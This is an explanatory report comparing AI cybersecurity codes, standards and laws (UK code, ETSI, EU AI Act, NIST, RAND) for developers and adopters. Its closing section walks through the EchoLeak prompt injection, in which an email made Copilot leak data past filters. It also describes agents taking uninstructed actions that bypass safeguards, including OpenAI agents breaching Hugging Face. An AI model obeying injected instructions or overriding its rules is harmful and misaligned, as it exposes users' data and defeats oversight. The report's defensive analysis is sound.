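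The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it. In the consultation on the code, 80% of the 123 respondents supported the plan, according to the *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* from DSIT, the ministry responsible for the code. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of how many other organisations will follow the code.

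The code defines five roles:

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. Google is one, and so is the insurer that fine-tunes a bought model.
- System Operators deploy an AI system in their own infrastructure, or do so for others under contract. The operators of America.gov would fit this description.
- Data Custodians control permissions for the data behind a system and are responsible for its integrity. The insurer's claims department might be one.
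- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected Entities are people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output.

The definition of Affected Entities seems to leave out the people an AI system affects most. If an employer's model rejects a job applicant, the applicant isn't an End-user, because she never used the model. On a literal reading, she isn't an Affected Entity either, because the decision affects her directly.

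An organisation can have several roles under the UK code. According to the UK government, a company that only uses other companies' AI components is likely to be a System Operator, and one that sells models without developing or deploying them is probably outside the code.

Twelve of the 13 principles have a line that begins "Primarily applies to". Eight of these lines name Developers and System Operators, and another three name both of those roles and Data Custodians. The line for Principle 8, on documentation, names only Developers. Principle 10, on communication with End-users and Affected Entities, has no such line, although its provisions give tasks to Developers and System Operators.

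Going by these lines, an adopter can skip only one of the 13 principles. The numbered provisions under each principle assign duties more specifically. Under Principle 5, for instance, Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians have to keep an inventory of their assets, but only System Operators have to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. Under Principle 6, only Developers have to keep separate environments for building and tuning models.

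### A duty for developers and a shared one

Provision 8.2 applies only to Developers. If they train a model on public data, they have to document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The UK government recommends that they record at least the source, such as the address of a web page, and the date and time they copied the data.

If a researcher reports that someone planted poisoned text on a public website for three days in March, a developer with these records can check whether it copied the site on one of those days. Without them, it may never find out whether its model was trained on the text. The records don't detect poisoning, and the code warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

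Adopters depend on developers to pass the records on, but the code only recommends that they do so. A developer could meet every requirement in Principle 8 and still leave its customers unable to tell whether the report from March concerns them.

Provision 2.6 requires both Developers and System Operators to ensure that an AI system gets only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that the risk has been assessed. This is close to NIST's least-privilege control, AC-6, but it applies specifically to AI systems and specifies who is responsible.

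The company with the invoice agent controls the agent's account, so it can apply much of this itself. But if the developer built the agent to need access to the whole mailbox to find invoices, the company can only accept that, ask for a different design or buy another product. The code gives the developer and the company the same duty without dividing it between them. If the agent later leaks the mailbox, the developer can point out that the company granted the access, and the company can reply that the product wouldn't work otherwise.

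The code could have avoided this by specifying what each party must do for the next, as it does in Provision 11.1. Developers provide security updates, where possible, and notify System Operators, who deliver the updates to End-users. Provision 3.2 does the same for threats that Developers can't resolve, which would include prompt injection. Developers have to tell System Operators, who take the threat into account and warn End-users.

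### From British code to European standard

The British government planned from the start to turn its code into an international standard through ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI first issued the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, it contains 72 separate principles that an organisation can track.

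A revised version, EN 304 223, then went through a three-month approval procedure to become a European Standard. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia had done so by the end of 2025.

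ETSI's provisions are almost the same as those in the British code. ETSI kept a reference to "the voluntary Code" in the definition of End-users, along with the odd definition of Affected Entities. The most important change is a note linking the roles to EU law, which says that Developers can be "providers" under the EU's AI Act, and that System Operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system.

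Despite that link, the standard doesn't seem to have formal legal status. If an organisation follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, the AI Act lets it presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223. A company could use the standard to organise its work or write a contract, but probably not to prove that it complies with the Act.

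The British trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that, as of January 2026, ETSI was still developing a method for assessing whether organisations meet the standard. It also reported that the British government would soon update its own code to match.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Provider and deployer roughly match developer and adopter, but a company that has a contractor build a system and sells it under its own name is the provider, even if it has never trained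 a model.

The Act has no general security duty for all AI. Its main duties depend on what a system is for or how capable a model is:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main security content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Following instructions, human oversight, monitoring and logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
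| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025 |

The later dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The December 2027 date applies to stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Their rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The August 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. EU lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of standards that would show providers how to comply.

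Article 15 would cover the model that screens CVs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers have to design a high-risk system for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. They also have to address threats including data or model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and breaches of confidentiality. The article therefore addresses the CV with hidden instructions more directly than a general duty to secure software would.

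But the article doesn't define how much security is "appropriate", and Article 55 doesn't define "adequate" either. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both articles. Until the standards are published, a provider has to decide for itself how many attacks its CV model must withstand, and an authority may later disagree.

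The EU treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, and meets that law's essential requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the European Parliament and Council repeated it in the AI Act only to make it easier to find. The provider still has to address accuracy and robustness separately.

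Under Article 26, the employer that uses the CV model has to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It also has to monitor the system, suspend its use and inform the provider if the system may pose a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Most of these duties concern careful use, and the security measures the employer must take under the article depend largely on the provider's instructions. Under the British code, System Operators should have their own recovery plans and access controls and run their own tests before deployment.

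Article 55 has the narrowest reach. It covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Only the largest developers have such models. They must protect the model and the computers that hold it, including by guarding the weights against theft. They must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Omnibus didn't postpone these duties.

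The delay may also last beyond the new dates. The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. A provider that sells its first copy of a CV program in November 2027 can keep selling the same program without meeting Article 15. If it later finds a weakness that it can fix only by redesigning the program, the redesign could subject it to all the duties, which gives it a reason to leave the weakness unfixed. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

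### When an adopter becomes a provider

Article 25 lists three ways in which a deployer or another third party takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The first two appear in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

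A substantial modification is one that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. An employer that updates its CV model with interview results may remain a deployer if the provider planned for such updates. If the employer retrains the model in a way nobody had assessed, it could become the provider.

The third route is easier to take by accident. A personnel department that sets up a rented general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may have changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one without altering any code. The department would then be responsible for the security of a system whose inner workings it can't see.

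The Omnibus gives such organisations some help. The first provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. The European Parliament and Council specified that this cooperation includes providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. They also made breaches of these duties punishable by a fine, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

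However, the first provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's supplier can include this restriction in its terms of use. The personnel department would then be the provider without any right to the documents it needs, unless it had negotiated for them. Adding the restriction costs a supplier much less than helping every customer that finds a new use for its chatbot.

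### A hard case: selling a fine-tuned open model

A ten-person firm might download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), fine-tune it on past hiring decisions and sell employers a service that ranks CVs. The firm would be running a model that it changed but didn't build, and putting its own name on the product.

Under the British code, the firm is a Developer because it adapts a model, a System Operator because it deploys the model for its customers, and a Data Custodian because it controls the hiring data. Every principle in the code is therefore relevant to the firm, even though it may have no security specialists.

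Some of the provisions suit the firm well. It has to assess the risks of the downloaded model and run its own evaluations before using it. If the model is poorly documented or secured, the firm also has to document why it chose that model. If the original developer follows the code, it has to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file. The firm can compare these with hashes of its own download to check that nobody has altered the weights in transit.

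The firm can document the hiring decisions it added, but it has no record of the web pages the model was originally trained on. If its only duty under provision 8.2 is to document the public data it obtained itself, its customers will learn almost nothing about where most of the model's training data came from. The UK government concedes that some provisions for Developers are less applicable to open-source models, and refers readers to a separate implementation guide.

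Under the AI Act, the firm is the provider of the CV service because it sells an AI system under its own name. It would be even if it hadn't fine-tuned the model. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so Article 15 will apply from December 2027, including the duty to address poisoning in components that others trained. The firm will therefore be responsible for a model whose training data it can't inspect, and it has even fewer ways than the model's developer to find a hidden behaviour.

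The Act may oblige the model's developer to help. Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The Act exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. It is uncertain how the rule applies to a published model, because a firm that downloads the files normally accepts a licence and never speaks to the developer.

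The Act also has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and it is less clear whether fine-tuning makes the firm one. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning creates a new model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest, as a rough test, that whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the changed version if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion words and the firm fine-tunes it on 100 million, the firm uses roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original computing power, far below the limit.

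That result spares a small firm duties it could hardly fulfil. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a modification too small to create a new model. Perhaps nobody will update the model's documentation. This matters for security because even a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or add a poisoned behaviour, and the computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor measure of either effect.

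A company could have the duties of a model provider without having changed the model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a model also counts as placed on the EU market when a system that uses it is placed there. If the original developer has expressly excluded the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat the company that brings the model into that market as its provider.

If the firm sold a tool for writing advertisements instead, the British code would give it the same roles and provisions. Under the AI Act, it would still be a provider, but Article 15 wouldn't apply because the tool isn't high-risk. The EU's approach is more proportionate to the harm a wrong answer can do, but less convincing for attacks that don't depend on the product's purpose. An advertising tool with access to customers' mailboxes is as exposed to prompt injection as a recruitment tool, and its security would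 depend on contracts and more general laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Offensive users and defenders without AI

Penetration testers appear in the British code and the ETSI standard mainly as people others should hire. Provision 9.2.1 recommends that Developers and System Operators use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems. Both must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, so that a tester who finds a flaw in their systems knows where to report it.

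If the testing firm runs its own AI agents, it becomes a System Operator and has to limit the agents' permissions and protect sensitive data, which should include its list of a client's weaknesses. But the code has no provision on how the firm could get access to a model that will help it find those weaknesses. A developer that prohibits hacking should make its users aware of the prohibition but has no further duty on this point.

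The AI Act doesn't regulate access for testers either. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European counterpart of US Cyber Command could use such a system without complying with Article 15 or 26. The unit could choose its own safeguards, but the exclusion includes no guidance on what they should be.

A hospital that doesn't use AI gets even less from the code. It is not a Developer, System Operator or End-user. At most it is an Affected Entity, which Developers and System Operators should support during and after a security incident. That provision seems to cover incidents in their own AI systems, not attacks in which a criminal gang uses a model against somebody else. The UK government also recommends setting out the process for this support in contracts with End-users, and the hospital has no such contract.

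Article 55 could protect the hospital indirectly. The AI Act's recitals, which explain the aims of the law, name offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks that developers should consider. A developer that reduces this risk makes its model less useful to the gang. But the gang can choose an open-weight model and remove the safeguards, or use a smaller model that Article 55 doesn't cover. The hospital's own duties come from general security law, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers many hospitals whether or not they or their attackers use AI.

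## Developers: guidance on protecting models and handling training incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the largest developers to secure their models adequately, but they have to work out for themselves what is adequate. More detailed advice is available from people who write only for developers. They can assume their readers hold the model weights and control training, so they can recommend measures that would make no sense for the company with the invoice agent.

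### Secure development, for builders and buyers

In July 2024, NIST extended its general framework for writing secure software to AI. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), address three groups:

- Model producers develop their own models, as Google does with Gemini.
- System producers build software around a model. The firm that wrote the invoice agent is one.
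- System acquirers buy a product or service that contains AI, like the company that uses the invoice agent.

The British code classes both model producers and system producers as Developers. Separating them is useful because the firm that wrote the invoice agent may be no more able than its customers to retrain the underlying model.

Booth and colleagues cover the work from collecting data to building a model into other software, but not running the finished system. Their document therefore doesn't cover how the invoice company should operate its agent, but it could help the company buy one by letting it state its security requirements in terms the supplier also uses. Booth and colleagues suggest that buyer and supplier agree who is responsible for each task and how each will show that it has done its part. Such an agreement would divide the duties that the British code often leaves shared,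 though a small company that rents a model on standard terms probably can't get one.

Each task has a priority of high, medium or low, where "high" means critically important for secure model development compared with other tasks. NIST now prefers to drop the priorities from the Cyber AI Profile because its readers differ so much. That is less of a problem here, because Google and a ten-person firm that fine-tunes a model both do model development. Booth and colleagues also label each piece of advice as a recommendation, a consideration or a note, so readers can tell what they should do from what they should only consider.

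Task PS.1.3 is to protect model weights from unauthorised access and modification. It has a high priority, and NIST's general software framework has no equivalent. The task comes with four recommendations:

1. Keep the weights separate from the training data, so that a thief who reaches one doesn't automatically get the other.
2. Continuously monitor the integrity of the weights and, for closed models, their confidentiality. A developer that publishes its weights has no secret to keep, but it still needs to know if somebody has altered the files.
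3. Give people and programs only the access they need.
4. Add measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, or an air gap, which means keeping the computers off outside networks.

Under a related task, PS.1.1, Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to the weights and ask developers to consider preventing all human access. A researcher at Google, for example, could then run experiments on Gemini through a program that returns the results, without being able to copy the weights.

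This is much closer to what a developer needs than the Cyber AI Profile's row on stored data, which doesn't mention weights even though NIST drafted it more than a year later. The weak point is the phrase "risk-proportionate" in the fourth recommendation, because Booth and colleagues don't specify how large a risk calls for an air gap. A developer could sign its files, give 500 employees access to them and call that proportionate.

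### RAND's five security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading ("frontier") AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, then identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. It found evidence that attackers had already used most of these methods against other targets. Finally, it defined a security level (SL) for each class of attacker.

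| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Interfaces that make copying harder, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
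| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Critical protections in hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The classes of attacker overlap in practice, and RAND describes them as thresholds on a continuous scale.

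At SL1, a developer can work much as any other company does. RAND advises it to rely on commercial security products, because building its own would probably create more weaknesses than it fixed. At SL5, RAND advises the developer to use only software and hardware that it has made itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. The developer must also put security ahead of keeping its service running. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a failure.

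RAND is also more confident about the lower levels. It defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the attackers each is meant to stop, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

The experts mostly agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the measures in SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others found unnecessary or unworkable. The top two levels are therefore best read as informed guesses about what would work.

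RAND's reason for setting fixed levels matters for any attempt to write one profile for everybody. RAND observes that general frameworks, including NIST's, increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, and that organisations can then reach very different conclusions about how much security they need. RAND finds this reasonable if an organisation mainly has its own business to lose. A shop that underestimates the risk to its sales forecasts will suffer most of the harm itself. But if Google accepted a high risk of losing Gemini's weights, it would also accept that risk on behalf of a county hospital, which a gang might later attack using the stolen model.

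A developer's risk tolerance is therefore partly a decision about other people's safety, which is usually much less true of an adopter's. RAND concedes that fixed requirements can be risky too, because a company may work through the list and neglect a weakness specific to its own systems. For this reason, it presents its levels as information for security teams, not as a standard.

The levels also cover only protection against weight theft, not against poisoning or misuse by people with legitimate access. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to knowledge of how to train a good model, listing 44 possible attacks and defining another five levels. This knowledge is harder to guard than weights because an engineer can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

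### What developers promise and what they have reached

Several developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger protection as their models become more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" once a model requires what Anthropic calls the ASL-3 standard. Those attackers included criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that develop a new method of attack for one target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states later.

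That is close to RAND's SL3. The evaluation criticised Anthropic for describing only vaguely the resources it would devote to this protection, without a figure outsiders could check. Other developers have promised less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, some have made no public security commitments.

It is harder to establish what developers have achieved. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart has contact with these companies because she co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for American developers, but she stressed that the estimate was her own. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for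 AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

These judgements may differ because the companies improved, or because the writers disagree about how many measures a company can lack and still count as SL3. RAND itself says it is difficult and even controversial to assess which real systems meet its levels. But none of the three estimates puts a developer firmly at SL4, so even on the most favourable one, a leading intelligence agency could probably use one of its standard operations to steal the weights of an important model.

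The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring because, according to RAND, the most advanced intruders usually stay undiscovered for years. RAND had also counted at least one leak of a leading model, arguably two, by 2024.

Unauthorised users can also gain access to a model without stealing its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. RAND's levels don't directly measure protection against this kind of breach, so Anthropic's customers couldn't tell from a good rating for the weights whether it could happen again.

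Promises like Anthropic's would be more credible if someone checked them. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors and concluded that successful regimes need capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. AI developers can choose from several sets of requirements, but outside the EU, verification and enforcement still depend largely on the developers' goodwill.

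Standards bodies have begun to formalise the levels. The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop on data centre security included a talk by Thiergart on an SL5 overlay and another on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). In the same month, NIST published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley, the draft analyses threats and security gaps in the buildings and computers that train and run models. An SL5 overlay would be useful to very few organisations, but it would give them much more than the mapping NIST plans as its developer overlay.

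SL5 may also have become more realistic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that developers can build SL5 facilities today with proven technology. This revises RAND's earlier view, but only for purpose-built centres that run finished models. Training is probably harder to protect, because the weights keep changing and researchers need to work with them.

### Who needs an isolated network?

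Some of this advice, such as SL5's isolated network, has little relevance to ordinary adopters. Google has an obvious reason to want one, since anyone who steals Gemini's weights gets the result of an enormous investment. RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training one early version, Gemini Ultra. To reach SL5, Google might have to rethink how it builds data centres and how its researchers work, which could take years.

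The invoice company couldn't afford this, and doing it would be a mistake even if it could. The company has no model weights to steal. Its agent has to receive invoices from outside and send them to a rented model, so it couldn't do its job in isolation. The company would benefit more from the most basic measures in SL1 and SL2, such as multifactor authentication, timely software updates, restricted accounts and training for the staff who approve payments.

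A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to mount a top-priority operation to obtain a model that an insurer has fine-tuned on its claims data, but the model may have memorised details from the claims. Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations keep track of models trained on sensitive data and decide whether to restrict them to people who are already allowed to see that data. The insurer can restrict access with its existing accounts and permissions.

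The ten-person firm that ranks CVs has even less reason to keep its original model secret, because anybody can download it. RAND sees no value in protecting individual copies of a published model. The firm should still guard the hiring data and its own fine-tuned version, and check that nobody has tampered with either. Although it is a developer like Google, it would gain little from most of the protections that SL5 adds to SL1.

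### When a developer's test harms somebody else

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' cyber capabilities. Advice on protecting model weights from theft doesn't address this kind of incident, in which others need protection from the developer's system.

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. NIST wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the National Law Review, the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though organisations that deploy agents can use the practices too.

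The ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal guidance, but the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If they are right, a developer whose test damages somebody's network may have to explain in court why it did not follow the practices. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the practices as progress on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had called for better preparation for AI incidents.

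The agencies divide the practices into five phases:

| Phase | Number of practices | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Assess the risk before a training run or test, and start only when the leadership accepts it; prepare safeguards and staff |
| Detect | 2 | Define what an agent may do, watch for anything beyond that, and check that the monitoring works |
| Respond | 2 | Preserve and analyse evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
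| Recover | 1 | Verify the safeguards before resuming, and record the remaining risk |
| Report | 3 | Inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

The most important new idea is the agencies' definition of an "SI control incident", in which one or more AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an SI control incident but didn't.

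Suppose the invoice agent pays £40,000 into the wrong account. If a criminal hid an instruction in an invoice, the agencies would regard the action as instructed, and the company has suffered an attack on its agent. If the agent bypassed the payment rules on its own because this was the quickest way to finish its task, it has caused a control incident. The company has lost the money either way, and may need to investigate for some time before it knows which happened. An attack calls for a search for the attacker, while a control incident may mean that the developer has to change the model.

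One event can also belong to both types. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems, it was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, while for OpenAI it raised the questions about control that the new practices address. The agencies recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent has compromised, including companies that were not its final target.

Some of the advice is useful only to organisations that train models. If an incident happens during training, the developer must make sure its response doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect in future. An adopter that switches off a misbehaving agent doesn't have this problem, because the agent isn't normally learning from being switched off. The agencies also want developers to preserve the model's weights and intermediate versions where an investigation needs them. The invoice company has neither, but it can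 keep its own logs and ask its supplier for the rest.

The reporting phase may be the hardest to put into practice. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses, after making any reports the law requires. Other developers could learn from a near miss that nobody outside the company noticed, but the company has little to gain by disclosing it. The National Law Review notes that the agencies don't discuss legal privilege, which can keep an internal investigation out of a lawsuit. It advises companies to have lawyers direct such investigations where appropriate, which could make companies more reluctant to share the results.

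### Two parts for incident response

NIST also plans to change its general guide to incidents, SP 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes the current version as a Community Profile for every organisation's incident response teams, which makes it another single document meant for everyone.

The plan is in NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the agency's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. According to MeriTalk, Part A of the revised guide would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. NIST is also considering a Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that could cause harm. A poisoned model would fit Part A, while a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice without an attacker's interference would fit Part B.

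NIST would thus divide the guidance by what went wrong rather than by the reader's role. This would help companies that are both developers and adopters, because they wouldn't have to decide during an emergency which role applies. But they would have to know the cause of the incident to choose the right part, and the invoice company might not know it for days. Both parts would need the same first steps, at least until an organisation knows whether an attacker was involved.

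NIST also plans work on logging, on sharing information about incidents, and on problems with data, models, agents and suppliers. It has set no deadlines for this work, and it may not produce Part B. If it doesn't, an adopter whose agent exceeds its instructions would have to adapt the October practices, which the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents.

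## Adopters: the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw and what a customer can change

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Microsoft's office programs. Employees use it to draft emails, summarise documents and search their organisation's files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal a customer's confidential data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711.

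### One email

EchoLeak was a prompt injection. The email looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions for Copilot. Nothing happened when it arrived, but if the employee later asked Copilot about a confidential project, for example, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's own documents and follow the instructions. Copilot would then pick out sensitive details and write an answer that made the employee's own software send them to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

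Copilot could read whatever the employee could. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could expose anything in the assistant's context (all the text it was working with), including earlier chats and fetched files. An attack on a finance director could therefore expose much more than one on an intern.

Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack. It had a filter to catch injected instructions, it removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and it restricted the websites from which an answer could load content. Aim's researchers got past all three.

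The public database GCVE (2025) records two severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which is high. Microsoft assumed that the damage would reach beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might alter some data, while the NVD score includes neither assumption. CISA recorded no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

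Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with the problem before it affected any customers. Customers would have found this hard to check, because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection could take data from an AI product in commercial use, though the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in "a dozen different products". EchoLeak was more serious than a version that needs a click because it needed none, but it was demonstrated by researchers and no theft is known.

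### What Microsoft could change and what its customers could

The repair took about five months. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that early attempts to block the attack's routes through the affected programs had failed. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

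| When | What Microsoft could do | What a customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | Separate outside emails from internal documents, filter inputs and answers, restrict where answers can send data, test against attacks | Limit employees' access to files, label confidential documents, restrict Copilot's connections to other services, keep logs |
| January to May 2025 | Block known routes, repair the service, decide when to warn customers | Apply the same general precautions, without knowing about the flaw |
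| After the repair | Publish a notice, look for similar flaws | Check logs for earlier abuse, review permissions and settings, switch Copilot off |

Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads text an attacker can influence, and can send data out. Removing any one of these should prevent this kind of theft. A customer could tighten file permissions to reduce the private data Copilot can reach. It could also use a setting that Aim mentions to stop Copilot from reading outside emails. But only Microsoft could close the route by which data got out, because that route ran through Microsoft's own software.

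Excluding outside emails makes little difference to a laboratory that uses Copilot only to search its own reports, but a law firm whose clients all write from outside might lose much of what it bought Copilot for. Customers also may not have had this setting before Microsoft fixed the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral report that the patches introduced options of this kind. Aim thought Copilot's default configuration had probably put most organisations using it at risk. If customers have to find and switch on a safeguard themselves, it will probably protect only a minority of them.

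Least privilege would have limited the damage but not prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral classify Copilot's retrieval of the email as a breach of that principle. Yet an auditor who checked only accounts might have found nothing wrong, because Copilot had no more access than the employee using it. The problem was that a stranger's text could direct how Copilot used that access. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers say an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

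### Why "secure the model" doesn't help an adopter

A customer told to "secure the model" couldn't have retrained Copilot's model or changed Microsoft's filters. GCVE labels Copilot an "exclusively hosted service", meaning it runs only on the supplier's computers, so the customer had no copy to update. The customer could have asked Microsoft whether the model was secure, but this would not have reduced the number of files an attacker could reach.

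The instruction is also too narrow for the supplier. Most of the changes Reddy and Gujral describe were to the software around the model. For example, Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside content before Copilot read it. A model better at ignoring hidden instructions would have helped, but Microsoft had other ways to block the attack.

An adopter needs instructions about things it controls: which outside text the system reads, which data it can reach, what it can do with that data, and who can switch it off. The right choices depend on the job. The company with the invoice agent can't exclude outside emails, because its invoices arrive that way, but it can keep the agent out of the rest of the mailbox and prevent it from sending messages. The laboratory could let Copilot search widely, but only through text its own staff wrote.

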